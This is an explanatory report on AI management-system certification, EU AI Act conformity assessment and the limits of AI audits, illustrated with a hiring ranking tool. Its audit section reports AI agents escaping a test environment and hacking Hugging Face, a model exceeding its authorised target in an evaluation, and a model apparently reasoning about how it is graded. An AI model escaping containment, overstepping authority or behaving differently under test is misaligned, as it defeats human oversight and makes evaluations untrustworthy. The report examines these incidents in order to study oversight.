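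A certificate for a management system doesn't certify a product. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certificates to carry a notice that they don't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for the software company Automation Anywhere goes further and rules out any implication that the company's products are certified. EY CertifyPoint's certificate for Google under the quality management standard ISO 9001 disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation. Certification doesn't establish legal compliance either. ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a management system certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit", and the European Commission has ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001 to gain the AI Act's presumption of conformity.

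It is hard to establish how many organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reproduces ISO's counts for sixteen standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, 676,232 for the environmental standard ISO 14001 and 96,709 for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 isn't on the list. Users of IAF's global database, CertSearch, can validate a particular certificate but can't list all those a certifier has issued.

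### Does certification change anything?

If certified employers wrongly reject 1% of applicants and uncertified ones 2%, certification may have halved the errors. The difference may also be a selection effect, meaning that careful employers were more likely to seek a certificate and already had the lower error rate. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare similar organisations, preferably before and after some of them obtain certificates.

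*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

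Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure, so better managers could still explain part of the growth. The growth might also have come from customers who require a certificate, and the companies could then have gained sales without improving their products. The small change in injuries is more relevant to job applicants, who get no share of the employer's extra sales.

Pollution is a closer parallel, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American industrial facilities, controlling for how likely each was to join ISO 14001. They found that joining improved compliance with government regulations. This is encouraging for management standards, since ISO 14001 doesn't set emission limits either. But these facilities already had legal limits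 to meet and could be inspected. An employer using a ranking tool often faces neither numerical limits nor inspections, so the result may not carry over.

A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would be difficult. Accredited certificates have existed only since late 2024, and researchers can't easily draw a sample from a database they can't browse. They would also need to know how each organisation's AI affected people before and after certification, but employers, for example, don't publish which job applicants they wrongly rejected.

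### Ali Enterprises

On 20 August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA issued a certificate to Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under the labour standard SA8000. The factory burned down on 11 September, killing nearly 300 workers, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012), a statement from the organisation behind the standard. (Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, put the toll at over 250.)

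Two inspectors had visited the factory and found that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety. Yet the fire trapped hundreds of people in a building with barred windows and only one open exit, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' advocacy group, says that a RINA subcontractor did the audit. It quotes Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, as saying that fire extinguishers were installed only on days when auditors visited.

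The German clothing retailer KiK, one of the factory's customers, also had an independent third party audit it four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left" (KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014)). An accreditation agency oversaw RINA, the certifier. The factory still had barred windows despite the standard and all these checks.

The case shows how an audit can fail, and some of the same weaknesses could affect AI. It can't show how often certificates are wrong, though, and a ranking tool doesn't kill people. ISO/IEC 42006 deals with one of the weaknesses by banning outsourced audits, but it doesn't deal with advance notice. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier agrees the audit dates with the client beforehand, and a guide normally accompanies each auditor. Short-notice visits are possible, for instance after a complaint, but they aren't routine. An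 employer could therefore tell its recruiters to review every low-ranked application carefully in the week of the audit and let them go back to skimming afterwards.

Software auditors have one advantage over the inspectors in Karachi, because a ranking tool can log who opened each application and when, while a missing fire extinguisher leaves no trace once someone has put it back. An auditor who picks her own sample from a full year of logs would notice if the careful reviews all dated from one week. This works only if the employer keeps such logs and the auditor asks for them.

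The SA8000 certificate should have helped to hold the factory owners to account, but after the fire their lawyer relied on it in their defence, according to a press report archived by News Sniffer. An employer accused of discrimination might use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

If the rejected applicant knows the certificate exists, she can complain to the certifier, which must investigate whether the employer's management system is working and pass a valid complaint on to the employer. It may also send auditors at short notice. The certifier, the applicant and the employer decide together how much of the outcome to make public. If the certifier finds serious failings, it can suspend the certificate, but it cannot make the employer interview her.

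## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of high-risk AI systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary and covers how an organisation runs itself. EU legislators borrowed the procedure from product safety law. The maker of a toy or a lift shows that the product meets the legal requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE marking and may then sell the product throughout the EU.

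Treating an AI system as a product puts most of the work on the provider, before the first sale. Because a ranking tool's effect on applicants also depends on the employer, the Act gives deployers some duties too, although nobody assesses in advance whether they fulfil them. For hiring tools, all of this applies from December 2027, after the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it by sixteen months. (The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes in colour within the text of the Act.)

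### From classification to the CE marking

The company that sells the ranking tool first works out whether the tool is high-risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety part of one, that needs a third-party check under product law, as is typical of software in a medical device. It is also high-risk if its intended use is in one of the eight areas of Annex III, which range from biometrics to the courts. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

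A provider can conclude that a system in one of these areas falls outside the high-risk class because it does only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a common format. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as a ranking tool does. A provider claiming the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removes the summary of that reasoning from the database entry, so outsiders can see which exemption a provider claimed but not why. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

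If the system is high-risk, seven articles set out what it has to achieve:

| Article | Subject | What the ranking tool's provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Look for ways the tool could harm applicants, reduce them, and test against limits chosen in advance |
| 10 | Data | Use sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Describe the design, data, tests and results |
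| 12 | Logging | Make the tool record events automatically |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Write instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known risks |
| 14 | Human oversight | Let recruiters understand, disregard and stop the tool |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and keep to it |

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data and incident reporting, and a clear division of responsibility. EN 18286 covers this requirement. Any provider may scale the system to its size if it keeps the rigour needed for its products to comply.

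After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and so takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It adds the CE marking, which can be digital, and registers the system in the EU database. The entry includes the declaration and the instructions for use, so a rejected job applicant could read how the provider of a hiring tool told employers to use it. But she couldn't learn from the database whether a particular company uses the tool, because only public bodies have to register as deployers.

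Once the tool is on sale, the provider has to monitor it and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination could qualify. But the provider doesn't see whom employers reject, so it can report only what employers tell it or what its own monitoring detects.

A provider must carry out a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, the provider of a hiring tool can retrain it every month within limits documented at the start without a new assessment, but would probably need one if the tool also began scoring recorded interviews. For a hiring tool, the provider itself decides in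 the first instance whether a change is substantial.

### Who does the assessing

Internal control, described in Annex VI, is one of the two main routes under Article 43. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements in the table. It also verifies that the AI system's design process and planned monitoring match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the AI system goes on sale. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has written a non-binding guide to help providers until the standards are ready.

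Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can demand access to the model if it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. It then issues a certificate, carries out periodic audits and must approve changes that could affect compliance.

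| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits, critical infrastructure, courts, and policing without biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in a medical device, lift or other regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires |

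When a biometric system will be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body (Zenner, 2024). This authority is the public body that enforces the rules on products already on sale.

No standard yet gives a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, since EN 18286 covers only Article 17. If the rules applied today, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would therefore need a notified body. Some manufacturers of regulated products could also need third-party assessment. Where product law lets them avoid it by following harmonised standards, they may do so for AI only if standards or common specifications cover all the AI requirements.

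AI systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including hiring, always go through internal control. The Act's recitals limit outside assessment of stand-alone systems "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers have experience in product safety and the risks here are different in nature. This is a reasonable case for starting slowly, because requiring certification without certifiers competent to judge fairness would lead to either long queues or careless certificates.

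Still, internal control leaves four of the five links of assurance with the provider, which makes the claim, chooses much of the criterion, produces the evidence and gives the judgement. Only the consequence comes from outside. If the provider tests the tool, finds that women need slightly better CVs than men to reach the same rank, and judges the gap acceptable, it can sign the declaration immediately. A notified body might also have accepted the gap, but the provider would have had to justify it to that body first.

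The Commission can extend the notified-body route to hiring and the other areas without new legislation. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Judging how well internal control works would require examining a sample of self-assessed systems after they go on sale.

### What TÜV Rheinland did not have to check

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It had approval for implants with medical-grade silicone but filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which assessed PIP's quality system and design documents. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.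 French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

PIP became insolvent, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman whose doctors had removed her implants, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.

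The Court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from one that fails in its task. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

A notified body is therefore responsible for how it carries out its assessment, but it doesn't guarantee the product. The judgment interpreted an older law on medical devices, so courts might treat the AI Act differently, but the same problem could easily recur. The provider of a face recognition system could submit test results from one version and sell a cheaper one. If the notified body followed the procedure and saw nothing suspicious, a person the system misidentified might get no compensation from that body.

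Under Annex VII, notified bodies examine the data and sometimes have to run their own tests, which gives them better tools than TÜV Rheinland used at the breast implant maker PIP. The annex requires periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones. The EU's newer medical device law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, so a manufacturer of diagnostic AI has to expect a surprise visit, while a seller of face recognition may not have to.

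### The missing notified bodies

By early December 2026, probably no notified bodies, or almost none, had been designated under the AI Act. The Commission must keep a public list of these bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 35* page. After legislators agreed on the 2026 amendment, Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, wrote that procedures could start only once further EU and national measures were in place, perhaps in early 2027. The codes that authorities need to describe what a body may assess became law only in July 2026.

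National governments caused part of the delay. They had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU*. Germany's implementing law did not clear the upper house until July 2026. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, welcomed the law in *KI-MIG* and called for designation procedures to be created quickly.

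As a stopgap, the amended Act lets existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI in them too, if they have already shown that they meet certain conditions. They have to apply for a designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. (The amendment's recitals describe this power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would end half a year before the rules for AI in products apply. The article itself gives no end date for the power.)

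Team-NB warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" AI regulation (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members would earn fees from conformity assessments, so its view of how many are needed calls for some caution, but the amendment's own recitals acknowledge the delays.

Demand for assessors may still shrink. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on a reform of medical device law. The TÜV-Verband, which also represents companies that sell independent checks, warned of fewer such checks and of exemptions from the AI Act.

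### What the employer has to do

None of these assessments covers the employer. Its duties are mostly in Article 26:

| Duty | Who owes it | Who outside learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system | Every deployer of a high-risk system | Nobody, unless an authority asks |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Every deployer | Nobody, unless an authority asks |
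| Monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a risk | Every deployer | The provider and the authority, if the deployer finds a risk |
| Tell people that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them | Deployers of Annex III systems | The applicants |
| Register the use of the system | Public bodies | Usually anyone who searches the EU database |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Public bodies and some private companies | The authority, which doesn't have to approve it |

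The duty to inform people helps the rejected applicant most, because she will at least know that software was involved. The other duties leave her dependent on others. The employer must give its human overseers training, authority and support, but normally only the logs will show whether they read past the first page of the ranking. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may have met the minimum requirement and still have no records to show an applicant who complains in the eighth month.

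Under Article 27, the deployer carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using the system. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of the impact assessments they already carry out under data protection law.

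The AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services such as health care, to do a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use most high-risk AI systems. The duty also covers anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A small town that uses an AI tool to hire two clerks therefore has to do an assessment, while a private employer that uses the same tool on 20,000 applicants doesn't. A bank has to assess the software that scores its borrowers, but not the software that ranks its job applicants. The number of people at risk would be a better test than the deployer's legal status.

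The employer may choose to look for bias anyway. The amendment allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they meet strict safeguards, but it explicitly does not require them to do so.

### When the employer becomes the provider

A deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that retrains an applicant-ranking tool on records of its past hires, in a way the provider never planned, may have to carry out its own conformity assessment.

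The third situation might apply to an employer whose recruiters use a general-purpose chatbot to pick the ten best applicants. The chatbot's provider never offered it for hiring, so the employer has arguably given it a high-risk purpose by using it that way. The employer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a declaration for a chatbot it didn't build.

Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must supply documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer with all of the provider's responsibilities and little of the evidence it would need to meet them. The rule does make someone responsible for the chatbot's rankings, but an employer that doesn't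 know about Article 25 is unlikely to carry out the required assessment.

### The postponement and its critics

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, so the Commission will write the AI requirements for industrial robots into the law on machines.

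The European Union gives two main reasons in the recitals: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Without standards, each provider would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed with its answer.

The case for waiting is strong for medical devices, because a manufacturer that needs a notified body can't lawfully sell its product if none is available, and patients may go without a useful diagnostic tool. Team-NB considered even the extra year too short, because designating assessors and carrying out the assessments both have to fit into less than two years.

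The case for delay is weaker for hiring tools. Providers assess these tools themselves, so the lack of notified bodies doesn't hold them up. The late standards make compliance harder, but providers may comply without them. The legislators also postponed the employer's duties, although an employer can keep logs and tell applicants about the software without a European standard. It does need adequate instructions from the provider, which is an argument for starting both sets of duties together. During the sixteen extra months, the employer will process about 26,700 applications, and a tool that misranks one in a hundred will misrank 267 of them. Applicants are harmed by a delay they did nothing to cause, although the Act wouldn't have prevented all of those mistakes, and discrimination and data protection law still apply.

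The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the readiness of standards and other support, with the new dates as a final limit. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. Providers can now plan for those dates, and late standards won't by themselves postpone the rules again, though legislators still could.

The treatment of older systems may have the longest-lasting effect. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The recitals extend this exemption to every later copy of the same type and model. A provider that sells its first copy of the ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore still sell the unchanged design in 2029 without any conformity assessment. The exemption also covers deployers, although those using systems intended for public authorities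 must comply by 2 August 2030. Most software changes often enough that the exemption may not last long, but a private employer that keeps an old, unaltered tool might never come under Article 26.

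## How much an audit can establish about a system

A notified body under the AI Act can demand a provider's training data and, as a last resort, access to the model, but most outside auditors see only what the company agrees to show them. An auditor who can only submit CVs to a hiring tool that ranks them will reach different conclusions from one who can also read the tool's logs and interview the recruiters, though neither can test every CV an applicant might send.

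### What auditors can see

With "black-box" access, an auditor enters inputs and sees the outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. "White-box" access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and retrain it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to material such as code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

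| What the auditor gets | What she can learn about the ranking tool | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How it ranks the CVs she submits | How it ranks CVs unlike hers |
| Model internals | Whether it infers an applicant's sex from other details | Whether recruiters follow the ranking |
| Training data | Whether it learned mostly from men's careers | How much that affects today's rankings |
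| Logs | How it ranked real applicants, and whose applications recruiters opened | Whether the low-ranked applicants deserved better |
| Documents | What the provider and employer say they tested and decided | Whether their account is true |
| Staff interviews | How recruiters say they use the ranking | What they do on a busy day |

When Casper and colleagues published their paper on AI audits, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly received black-box access, which let them query a model but not inspect its internals. The paper's main objection to this is that a system has far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. A system can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. Auditors with access to the model's internals can search systematically for inputs that cause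 failures. They can also retrain the model to find out whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Outputs are direct evidence of how a system behaves, whereas source code or training data supports only indirect conclusions. The same test also works on different systems, and companies don't have to reveal trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

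In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested what deeper access adds to an audit. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the networks' size, how many queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models. More queries reduced the error in the estimate by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing network was large enough. Deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information needed to estimate it. An auditor who wants to compare how often the ranking tool selects men and women should therefore ask for more queries before asking for the weights.

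Access mattered more when the task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors by how often they rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one layer of its internal calculations. But even with full access and the most data, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on.

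Auditors can only check the records that developers keep, and Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documentation as time-consuming and optional. Kim and colleagues designed interview questions for everyone involved with a system, from its leaders to the people it affects, and a rubric for judging the answers and documents. They tried this method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each. The researchers ran both trials themselves, so other auditors might find less.

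Auditors also need time. The UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information.

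Outsiders gained little more access after a serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had also asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

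OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The 91-page report may well be accurate about that week, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack in June.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor submits 3,000 randomly chosen applications to the ranking tool and finds no wrong rejections. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the tool fails with probability *p*, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can calculate the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

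(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. A tool with that failure rate would fail 1,000 times in a million uses, or 20 times a year at an employer that used it 20,000 times a year. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the auditor would need three million clean tests.

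The bound is much looser for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 applications came from parents returning from leave, the tool could still wrongly reject about 5% of such parents. To tighten the bound for this group, an auditor has to test many more of their applications, even if the overall result looks excellent.

When a sample is too small to settle whether a system meets a limit, the verdict depends on which side has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which one side starts with the benefit of the doubt, like a defendant in court. The employer's internal auditor found five wrong rejections in 400 applications, which implied between 65 and 460 a year against a limit of 100. On this evidence, the tool passes if the auditor has to prove that it breaks the limit, but fails if the employer has to prove that it doesn't. Whoever commissions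 an audit should decide who has the burden of proof before the testing starts.

### When the tests don't match real use

The rule of three works only if the tests are independent, resemble real use and reveal every failure, and if the system stays the same afterwards. An auditor could violate the first condition by making 30 slightly different copies of each of 100 CVs. If the tool treats the copies alike, she has effectively run 100 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. She could violate the second by submitting neatly formatted CVs to a tool that usually receives blurry scans.

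Language models can also answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a prompt.

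Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would answer correctly four times in a row in 0.97⁴, or 89%, of cases. Kelly and colleagues also chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary work. But the difference between average accuracy and consistency matters to job applicants. If the ranking tool uses a language model, the same CV might rank 40th on Monday and 300th on Tuesday. An auditor who submits each CV only once can estimate the average error rate but won't discover that a CV's rank varies between runs.

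A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI built an evaluation, informed by the Hugging Face incident, to test whether a model would exceed its authority to complete a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

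This is a large improvement, but zero failures in, say, 100 runs would still leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more serious problem. In at least half of the runs of what may have been the same test, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", a broad term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario.

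The post gives a reason not to apply the rule of three. If Astra avoids failures because it recognises the test, running three million more tests that it also recognises won't help. The post doesn't prove that the result is wrong, because a model can think about its grade and still behave just as well in real use. OpenAI acknowledged in a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. It added that readers should weigh the clean results alongside the remaining failures, its findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated, and the limits of its monitoring.

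Finally, the system can change after the audit even if its model doesn't. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". A company might rewrite the standing instructions, relax a filter, connect a new data source or send some requests to a different model. Suppose that a week after the audit, the employer tells the ranking tool to prefer applicants who currently have a job. The 3,000 clean tests would then describe a version that is no longer in use. The auditor could detect some changes by resubmitting the same few hundred CVs every week and comparing the ranks, but the employer would have to keep giving her access.

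### Companies that answer auditors differently

A dishonest company can give auditors different answers from those it gives ordinary users, show them a biased sample of its decisions, or explain unfair decisions in ways that sound fair. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes these as known weaknesses of black-box audits.

Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small models to simulate one such deception, in which the developer reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. Auditors who saw only the final answers detected this no better than chance. Auditors with access to all the internal layers had an average score of about 0.7, which is still far from reliable. The models had only five inputs each, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to a commercial ranking tool.

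Auditors do better when they know something that the company can't control. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor compares the company's answers with the answers she would consider likely. Another approach is to include some queries whose true answers she has already obtained elsewhere, for instance through the service that ordinary customers use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the odds of catching a company this way. In the simplest case, where every such query would expose a false answer, they are:

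chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ

If a company alters 50 of its 1,000 answers, an auditor who can verify 20 of the 1,000 has a 64% chance of catching it. If she can verify 60, her chance rises to 95%. If the company alters only ten answers, verifying 20 gives her an 18% chance.

Some researchers would replace the queries with cryptographic proofs that a company calculated its fairness results correctly. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* points out that such a proof doesn't show whether the data reflects the system's real answers.

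If the provider of the ranking tool is under suspicion, the employer can supply independent evidence. The employer's logs record how the tool ranked real applicants before anyone proposed an audit. If the tool hasn't changed since then, the auditor can resubmit those applications through the provider's audit service and compare the rankings. If the employer is under suspicion, its logs aren't independent evidence, so the auditor would have to find the applicants and ask them what happened. An auditor who depends on the employer's fees may be reluctant to do this.

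### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had to tell readers how far to trust a conclusion. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for figures that don't make sense. They then report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, they also test the company's records and controls and confirm important facts with outsiders such as its banks. They can then give the opinion that the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, but it isn't a guarantee.

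Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea to developers of the most capable AI. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take the company's word for:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries, some documents and key staff | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
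| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some model internals, decision records and staff from many departments | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, data and records, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent; several independent teams, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

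An AAL-1 auditor might report that, after three weeks of querying a system, she found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles an accountant's limited assurance. At AAL-2, she might report that she repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. She can rule out significant deception by a determined company only at AAL-4. AAL-4 audits might one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would rely on the other's claims.

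In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so by their account no company had reached AAL-2. They thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that the two higher levels might during 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. In some other fields, an engagement at AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit. The investigation at OpenAI in August 2026 was shorter than AAL-1 requires, but the two aren't directly comparable because the investigation concerned one incident and took place on the company's premises.

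The prices are loose estimates, and few employers would pay them to check a hiring tool. A cheaper audit can still borrow the most useful part of the scheme, a plain statement of what the auditor took on trust. If she never checked that the tested version was the one the recruiters use, she should say so on the first page of her report.

### Auditing the parts together

Even a thorough audit of a model can miss a failure that arises when a company connects the model to other software and to people. The aerospace industry has audited such connections since the 1960s. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. They happened partly because of how Boeing had combined new control software with the aircraft and its pilots' training. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on comparable audits for AI.

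The team searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from its own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, about 2,800 remained. Reviewers screened these for audits of how a system's parts, surroundings or neighbouring systems interact, not just of the model. They found 58, about 2% of the documents screened. Many of the others weren't about auditing AI, so this figure doesn't show what share of AI audits cover integration.

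The field was still immature. Almost two-thirds of the 58 documents (66%) proposed an audit method without applying an existing one. They described more than 28 approaches and assessed 33 different qualities, the most common of which was technical performance (69%). Three qualities were specific to integration, and few documents assessed any of them:

| Quality | Share of the 58 documents | What it could mean for the ranking tool |
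|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 10.3% | The applicant database passes every CV to the tool without garbling dates |
| Completeness | 8.6% | The audit covers every office and type of job where the employer uses the tool |
| Oversight | 6.9% | Recruiters have the authority to overrule a ranking |

Some researchers described their work as an audit of a system but measured only the accuracy of its model. Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal, and only a quarter of the documents discussed direct involvement by outside suppliers. Davis and colleagues argue that most of these exercises resemble evaluations more than formal audits, because they lack both an independent auditor and an established standard. The literature search ended in 2024 and covered mainly academic work in English, so it misses newer methods and unpublished work by companies.

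About 12% of the documents concerned hiring. In one of them, auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they couldn't get access to the others, and they properly disclosed that limit. But an applicant goes through the whole hiring process, and she may miss out on an interview even if each part passed its own test. For example, the database could drop the last page of her CV, the tool could rank her 300th, and the recruiter could read only the top 50 applications.

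## What makes an outside auditor report bad news

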